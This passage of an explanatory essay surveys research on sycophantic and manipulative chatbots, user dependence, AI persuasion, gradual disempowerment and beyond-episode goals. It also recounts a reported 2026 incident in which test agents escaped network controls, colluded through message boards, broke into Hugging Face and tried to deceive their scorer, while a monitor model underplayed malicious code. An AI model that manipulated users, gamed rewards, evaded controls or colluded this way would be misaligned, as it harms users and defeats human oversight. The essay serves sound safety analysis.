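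Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were two to three times as large for the imagined quarrels. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

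The researchers measured what people intended to do about their quarrels, not what they did, and heard only one side of each real quarrel. Everyone in the live experiment talked to either the flattering model or the less flattering one, so some of the difference may come from the less flattering model making people too hard on themselves. The ratings would still be worrying, because a developer who trained a model on them would be rewarding flattery.

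Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tried this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a travel-booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted that encouragement.

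The model learned this behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded it. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions of themselves and gave everyone else proper advice, so someone who tested it on ordinary users would have seen nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to manipulate in subtler ways.

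The model was small and far behind current ones, and its users were artificial. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, which presumably made them easier to spot than real vulnerable people would be. So the results don't show how common such behaviour is in commercial assistants, but they do show that a developer can't rely on most users giving sensible feedback if the model can tell which users don't.

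### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models over about a week in December 2025. The lead researchers, who worked at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to find conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant.

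Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

Rates per conversation can make the risk to a person look smaller than it is. Someone who talks to an assistant three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. At the average rate, 0.8 of them would involve a severe risk of false beliefs. (In reality, a small number of users probably have most of these conversations.)

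Claude usually agreed with false beliefs that users already held, sometimes over dozens of exchanges, and seldom invented them. It told some users that they were prophets, and others that intelligence agencies were watching them. These users kept asking for confirmation and building on it. Dai's believer had no way to make himself certain, but an assistant that agrees at any hour brings people closer to certainty.

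Other users asked Claude to write their messages to partners and relatives and sent them word for word. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and for those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words, or adopted its moral verdicts, in ways that went against their own values. People seem fairly good at noticing that they have acted out of character, but much worse at noticing that they have been misinformed.

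These risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Their classifiers analyzed each conversation separately, so they wouldn't detect a user slowly coming to rely on Claude over several months.

Relying on an assistant isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS and loses nothing that matters to her. In Christiano's arrangement, users need to keep the ability to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The bakery owner can safely forget how to do her accounts by hand, but if she forgets what healthy accounts look like, she can no longer tell whether to trust her assistant's advice about the second shop.

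### Persuasion

Flattery mostly strengthens what someone already thinks, but AI systems can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with human ones in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

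The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the policies for the experiment and had about eight paid hours to research them, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI system that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
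|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also changed what people did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The debaters typically wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster, rather than through superhuman insight into psychology.

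This is mildly reassuring, since a user could ask for shorter answers. But amplification depends on assistants that supply a lot of relevant information quickly, so she would lose much of what makes them useful. The AI's lead over humans was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

The researchers had instructed these AI systems to persuade, which a user normally wouldn't ask an assistant to do. An assistant can also help a user by changing her mind with true and relevant information. But she may be unable to tell this from a one-sided case, particularly if the friends who would have argued the other side can't argue as well as the assistant.

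### Handing over one task at a time

In his 2023 talk, Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems run factories, write most software and do most financial trading. He remarked that most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does. In the world he described, there may be nobody who knows how such things work. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, but the less people understand, the more they have to judge AI systems by results and depend on other AI systems to notice when something has gone wrong.

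Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI system plotting against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because they have always needed people to do the work. About 60% of America's national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its economy. If AI systems did the work instead, most people would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

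Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so those skills can disappear before AI can do the work.

Each of these steps can be a sensible decision for whoever takes it. Suppose a town has 1,000 firms, and each can save £10,000 a year by replacing its staff with AI. Each replacement costs every one of the 1,000 owners £15 a year, because fewer residents can afford what they sell and the council pays residents less attention. An owner who acts alone is £9,985 better off. But if all of them do it, each saves £10,000, loses £15,000 and ends up £5,000 worse off. (The numbers are invented.)

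An assistant that perfectly understood its owner's interests would still advise her to replace her staff, because she gains £9,985 whatever the others do. She could reach the same conclusion after years of thought, with excellent information and no flattery. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. This is a harder problem for Christiano's suggestion than flattery is, because it can arise even when everyone's judgement is good.

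For a while, people might not mind losing influence, because they would still be getting richer. Later, they might struggle to afford land and energy if AI systems could use them more profitably.

People might notice what is happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026) makes this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", in which every feedback loop makes matters worse. In history, people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their direction. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Even the expectation of powerful AI may change what people do, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank by sending its customers to withdraw their money.

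He is right that nobody can predict the outcome from current trends. The owners in the example could agree to keep their workers, and each would be £5,000 better off than if they all replaced their staff. Their assistants might even help negotiate the agreement. But businesses in a neighbouring town without such an agreement could then undercut them.

Kulveit and colleagues also considered resistance, and they argue that people would try to use the state and culture to protect their economic position while companies were spending money to capture both. The timing of resistance probably matters a great deal, because strikes lose nearly all their power once employers no longer need the workers. Jedlička doesn't predict a good outcome either. He thinks the worst disruption may come from social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive.

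### Whether wanting to stay in control is enough

Christiano answers much of this by arguing that people want to be well informed and in control *now*, so these are short-term preferences too. An assistant that flatters its user into a false belief, or makes her unable to manage without it, is failing at its task. On this view, the experiments on flattery show what happens when developers train assistants badly, and don't count against serving short-term preferences.

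This is correct, because Christiano means the preferences users would have on reflection, but the assistant still has to find out that its user wants to stay in control, and ratings are a poor way for it to learn this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then chose among the replies using a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer and had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The replies it selected took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random, however many there were to choose from.

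This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, because the preference model didn't favour the harmful replies. But it gave almost no weight to the wish for control that Christiano relies on.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may also really want to hand over their decisions. If a user would still want this after careful thought, an assistant that made her decide everything herself would be ignoring her wishes. A user's wish for control also covers only her own affairs, so every owner in the town can be fully informed and in complete control of her own assistant while the owners together lose control of the town.

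### Rating advice after seeing the results

Users who had acted against their own values did give Claude lower ratings, which suggests that feedback improves once people have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea. (The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation".)

Suppose a shopper is considering a television that is worth 1 to her if it meets her needs and −1 if it doesn't. The true chance that it does is 20%, so buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If a chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90%, she will expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rate the conversation accordingly. The false claim has raised her rating by 1.4. If she rates the conversation only after finding out whether the television suits her, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her.

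Letting people suffer real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate what would happen and show the result to the rater. The simulator must not see the chatbot's claims, or the chatbot could influence the simulation too. Without those claims, the simulator's mistakes may make the ratings less accurate, but they don't create an incentive for the chatbot to lie.

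Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model that played the customer. When the simulated customer rated the chatbots immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell. In one case, a chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people.

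| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, so those ratings were practically useless for telling which one was serving them better, but the difference was obvious after a short delay.

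A shopper can quickly find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but the bakery owner won't know for years whether her second shop was a good idea. Simulating those years requires the foresight she lacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated processes.

Hindsight also helps only if the user's standards stay the same. The centenarian in Armstrong's example would be satisfied with either philosopher. Most of the people in Sharma and colleagues' data who had acted on false beliefs still held them afterwards, so their delayed ratings would probably be as favourable as their immediate ones.

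Delayed ratings also conflict with MONA, which deliberately avoids rewarding a step for what follows from it. Collecting ratings early encourages flattery, but collecting them late gives the system a reason to set up a cheat that raises its ratings later. The best time to collect them probably depends on whether users are more likely to misjudge the advice or to miss how the system got its result.

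### Training assistants to make their users more capable

Sharma and colleagues propose that developers train models partly to empower users. Their test suggests that current models can already write suitable replies, since the preference model sometimes chose another reply over one that left the decision with the user. If half of a model's replies to a prompt take over the user's judgement, the chance that four independent replies all do so is only 1 in 16, so a developer who could reliably recognise the better replies would usually have one to reward.

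Recognising them is harder. The AI grader in that test sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". If developers used this grader's judgments to train an assistant, it would probably learn to add the phrase and keep making users' decisions for them.

Another approach measures how many different outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of which ones she likes. Reinforcement learning researchers have a formal measure of this kind, also called empowerment. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment. If the bakery owner can rent any of four shops, she has 2 bits, and if her assistant finds four more, she has 3.

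This would suit an assistant that doesn't know its user's deepest values, but it has odd consequences. Four good shops and four awful ones count for more than five good ones. Signing a lease leaves the user with fewer options, even though the purpose of having them was to choose one. Dai had already warned that an assistant can't tell which options are worth keeping unless it knows what they are for.

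His example of the believer is an even greater difficulty. An assistant that tried to increase what its user can do might give the believer the power to make himself certain, since he couldn't do that before. Christiano's plan needs users who can judge better, and giving people more power doesn't necessarily improve their judgment.

Developers could test judgement directly by giving half of a group of overseers an ordinary assistant and the other half one that asks for their opinion before it offers advice. After six months, they could take both assistants away and see which group finds more of the mistakes hidden in a set of plans. Sharma and colleagues also call for randomised trials and for research that follows users across many conversations. They mention two trials of prolonged AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits to users' wellbeing, though wellbeing isn't the same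 as judgement.

Even if the more demanding assistant did better in such a trial, people might not choose it. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that told them they were right, and a company that sells a less agreeable model may lose customers to its competitors.

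## Whether assistants trained on short tasks stay confined to them

A user with excellent judgement can still lose control if her assistants have goals she didn't give them. An assistant could have goals about what happens next year even if it spent every day on short tasks. Christiano's suggestion assumes that assistants won't have such goals, because each one only helps the user with what she is doing now.

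### A ten-minute task and a five-year goal

Suppose the bakery owner has an assistant that answers emails from her suppliers. Each reply takes ten minutes, so the task is short. The developer who trains the assistant could rate each reply separately, or could let it answer emails for a month and then reward it for how much money the bakery saved. The training episode, which is the period of activity that a reward covers, lasts ten minutes in the first case and a month in the second. With either kind of training, the assistant's own goal might be only to write the current reply well, or it might be to still be in use in five years.

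An assistant that does short tasks can still be trained over long episodes. If each episode lasts a month, an assistant that spends ten minutes on each email may learn to be generous to a supplier today so that it can extract concessions from him in three weeks. An assistant trained one reply at a time can also contribute to a three-year plan if the owner rates each reply by how well it serves the plan, as in MONA.

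Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee a short-term goal. An assistant whose goal is to still be in use in five years has a reason to write excellent replies now, because developers replace assistants that write bad ones. Throughout training, it would behave just like an assistant whose only goal was to write good replies. Ratings can't remove the long-term goal if the goal never makes the replies worse. Carlsmith calls this a beyond-episode goal, and thinks an AI system that schemed would be motivated by goals of this kind.

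### What short objectives teach

Barak and Edelman thought that AI systems would mostly keep to short-term goals, partly because it is hard to train systems to pursue long-term ones. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a long series of actions, it learns little from attempts that reach a dead end on the way. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰) get through 10 steps, but only about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) get through 100. A developer would need about 170 attempts to get one that completes 100 steps, and about 28,500 to get one that completes 200.

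The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If the chance of a dead end at each step is 0.5%, about 61% of attempts get through 100 steps. A developer can therefore train a system on short tasks until it rarely gets stuck, and then give it longer ones. Software tasks also resemble chess in that a program can often score the result and restart the task.

The successes of reinforcement learning are no longer mostly limited to games and other simple settings, as Barak and Edelman could fairly say they were in 2022. The model that topped the AppWorld leaderboard learned from final results alone, METR has estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI has run agents for days at a time. The weakening signal therefore no longer looks like much of a barrier to training systems on long software tasks, though it may still be one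 for tasks where a single attempt takes ten years and nobody can repeat it.

Barak and Edelman also predicted that there would be powerful systems trained on short objectives. Their main example was the language model, which learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). They estimated that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, while future AI systems would train on about a trillion, which would take a worker half a million years to read. (They wrote 5 million years, but their figures give a tenth of that.) So even a system that spends years in a job will have acquired most of its abilities beforehand, by learning to predict the next token.

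This was a good prediction about where the abilities come from. But developers now add reinforcement learning on much longer tasks, and that later training may matter more for what a system tries to do with its abilities.

Barak and Edelman's most important claim here is that a long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if the goal is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it. They imagine an AI programmer that gets a reward whenever its code passes some tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores from then on. They say it won't, because training taught it to maximise the reward for each task separately rather than the total across tasks.

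They make the same point about a language model that writes "blah" forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model loses 10 points for each unexpected word and 3 for each word of ordinary prose. It would lose 3,000 points on a thousand words of prose. It would lose 100 on the first ten "blah"s, but almost none on each one after that, because they would be easy to predict. A model that chose words to lose the fewest points overall would therefore write "blah" a thousand times. GPT-3, the leading language model when they wrote, did not do this, because it had learned to predict each next word of text that people had written.

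These examples show that a system needn't care about the sum of its rewards, even if that sum can be calculated. They are less reassuring about beyond-episode goals, because such goals can easily have the required link to the training objective. The email assistant's wish to be in use in five years is causally related to its training objective, since good ratings help it stay in use. The same is true of almost any distant goal that the assistant could pursue better by surviving training.

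Training may still not produce such a goal. Caring about good replies directly seems simpler than caring about something else and working out that good replies are a means to it, so training may well favour the direct version. Barak and Edelman's argument requires that the assistants people rely on care about good replies directly. They admit that training in short episodes might create long-term goals by accident, though they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning a system that is supposed to have such goals.

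### Training that looks further ahead than its designers intended

The length of an episode isn't always what the developer thinks it is. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration with a very small learner that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
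| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately but loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training counted only the current reward, so a properly short-sighted learner should defect every time, and with ordinary training it did.

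They then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learning system. Several learners train side by side, and at intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own training still counted only the current reward, yet the population often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the program compared scores, so copying the best scorers favored behavior with delayed benefits that each learner's own training did not count.

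A simpler method, Q-learning, also went wrong in three of five runs, with no selection involved. In those runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues explain that it usually repeated its last move, so most of its rewards came from cooperating after cooperating (0) or defecting after defecting (−0.5). This made cooperation look better than it was for a learner meant to maximize only its immediate reward.

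Moving the learners between copies of the game largely fixed the problem, because the benefit of a learner's cooperation went to whichever learner came next. But the same remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where the learner had to predict which articles people would click on. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further, and readers with narrower interests are easier to predict. The extra change in interests appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, so only fairly accurate learners benefited from changing their audience.

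The researchers designed the simulation so that readers could be changed, and all the learners were tiny, so these results provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The later MONA experiments showed that short-sighted training can prevent language models from cheating over several steps, but they didn't add another round of selection to the training, as companies do. If a developer rates every reply separately but keeps whichever version of its assistant retains the most subscribers after six months, it is rewarding effects that last six months.

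### Why developers may want long-term goals

So far the long-term goals have been accidents. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to create them on purpose, because customers want long-term results. A company wants to be as profitable as possible in a year's time, and would rather buy a system that aims at this than one that needs a new instruction every hour. (He notes that this is still a long way from wanting a system that cares about the galaxies in the year five trillion.)

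Even safety training pushes assistants toward long-term concerns. Developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't go off for ten years. The training may consist entirely of short conversations, but the harm it is meant to prevent can be far in the future. Carlsmith adds that people have many such concerns, including that nobody should poison the drinking water a century from now, and won't accept an assistant that ignores those concerns to finish an immediate task.

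However, avoiding a disaster usually takes much less steering than achieving a success. Carlsmith points out that there are far more ways for next year's drinking water to stay clean than for a company to make a billion dollars. An assistant can refuse to explain how to build a bomb by following a rule, without planning for the next decade. An assistant that wanted to minimise bombings over the next decade would refuse too, but it might also interfere with people it considered dangerous. Both would refuse in training, so the developer might not know which one it had trained.

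A user could also turn a short-term planner into a long-term agent, for example by writing a small program that prompts it every morning with "What should this company do today to be worth the most in ten years?" and carries out the answer. Each request is short and the planner may have no lasting goal, but the combined system pursues one for ten years. Yudkowsky has said that such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being something very dangerous.

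Carlsmith shares the worry but thinks the remark proves less than it seems to, because a wrong command can make many useful things dangerous, including a well-aligned AI system. He adds that a tool people can misuse doesn't raise all the same problems as a machine already pursuing its own ends. He is right about the machine's motives, but a developer who sells the planner to millions of customers still has to expect that some of them will write the program.

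### When limited tests spread to another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

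The tasks were narrow. Each agent had to break into one program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on METR's behalf over six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

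The trouble started with impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. Agents given these programs looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the proof without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read their records, so the agents could have handed in the calculated proof and got full marks.

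Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 of them wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 were interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.)

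So a limited task doesn't limit the means an agent will use. The agents sought access, allies and information because these are useful, which is also why an AI system with a plan for the next century would seek them. Some of the agents had enough computing budget to run for days, which was evidently long enough for gathering resources to seem worthwhile. An agent that gets a week to pass one test has this incentive even if its goals end with the test, unlike Carlsmith's short-sighted adviser, which seeks only a reward for its current suggestion.

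Some agents also accepted a loss on their own task for the sake of later gains, which Barak and Edelman said their AI programmer wouldn't do. In this case, the gains would go to other agents. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but might show the rest how to cheat. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then decided that its own chances were already close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. Others set up scripts to send back information after their own runs had ended, and the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with more time left.

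Training agents to work together would be a more ordinary explanation for what sounds like a beyond-episode goal. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop, the internal model behind most of the attack "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, and the agents may have taken messages on the board for instructions. If training rewards agents for helping a group, they may help any group they come across, without a plan for the future.

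Training may also have encouraged the cheating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation, and warns that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. These findings are consistent with Barak and Edelman's claim that goals emerge when they are linked to the objective, provided the objective is understood as what training actually rewarded, which differed slightly from what OpenAI intended. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so the idea that training encouraged it remains a plausible guess.

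Their findings show little sign of goals that reached much beyond the tests. Most of the agents' joint projects were attempts to deceive the scorer. The agents often looked for ways past automatic security checks, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection between its systems and the test, though that agent's record ends soon afterwards. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of those still running decided to wait.

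This is only weak evidence that the agents had no longer-term goals. Their records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators also didn't test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. But the incident may also overstate the risk from ordinary assistants, because most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. We can't infer from the incident how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way, although Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

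In an essay written before the incident, Carlsmith said he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI system going rogue to pursue strange long-term goals. Systems that misbehaved were mostly pursuing recognisable goals, such as being helpful or finishing the task. The July attack was far larger than anything he was describing, but it seems to be of the same kind. It also makes his observation less comforting, since the harm to Hugging Face was no smaller because the intruders were only trying to pass a test.

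### Keeping systems short-term, and what it costs

Barak and Edelman would like researchers to put more effort into building AI systems that are restricted to short time horizons but just as powerful as those that aren't. Such systems could also monitor other AI systems. Barak and Edelman don't expect the restriction to make AI much less useful, because they think most of its usefulness will come from short-term work.

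Carlsmith would focus more on AI systems' motives than on their time horizons. In the same essay, he argues that developers should mostly avoid giving AI systems long-term goals of their own, and instead train them to follow instructions and reject any action that amounts to going rogue. Such systems would be guided more by standards for their own conduct than by the future people hope for. Like Christiano with act-based agents, he thinks this leaves more room for error, since a system with a slightly odd idea of honesty may still reject every dangerous option it actually encounters.

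He accepts that this has weaknesses. If a system has a long-term goal, it may look for the nearest route to it that its rules don't forbid. He also thinks it is extremely dangerous to depend on the scruples of machines that are smarter than people and have alien motives, and he would want to stop doing so quickly.

Many of the agents in July recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. Another proposed using a computer the agents had broken into to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person rather than a machine), and the first agent complied. The agents therefore observed a rule against misleading a stranger by email while ignoring the rule against breaking into computers. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on, reasoning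 that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and control the resources needed to build them. They worry about systems that plan over long periods much better than people can. If such a system is trying to maximise its reward, and people can withhold that reward, it has an incentive to remove people from the process. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because a capable planner has reason to behave well during tests.

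A law like this would address the goals that customers are most likely to pay for, which is both its appeal and its main drawback. It would also need to define "long-term". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran for days at most, so a law that applied only to agents running for several months would not have covered them. A threshold of a few hours would have, but it would also cover many of the coding agents that companies want to use. And a rule about how developers train a model wouldn't stop a customer from pursuing a long-term goal by asking a permitted planner the same question every day for ten years.

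Even without a law, developers can keep the steps short by making an agent stop regularly for approval. The faster the agent works, the more these stops lengthen the job relative to the time it would otherwise take. Suppose a job would take a person 40 hours, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each hour's worth of work. The reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. If the agent works at human speed, they make the job about 17% longer. If it works thirty times as fast, it could finish the job in 80 minutes without reviews, but would take eight hours with them, which is six times as long. A competitor that skipped the reviews would have a large advantage, which would grow as agents got faster.

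AI reviewers could remove most of the delay, but the July investigation gives some reason for caution. One agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the agent's record but did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to look again, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.
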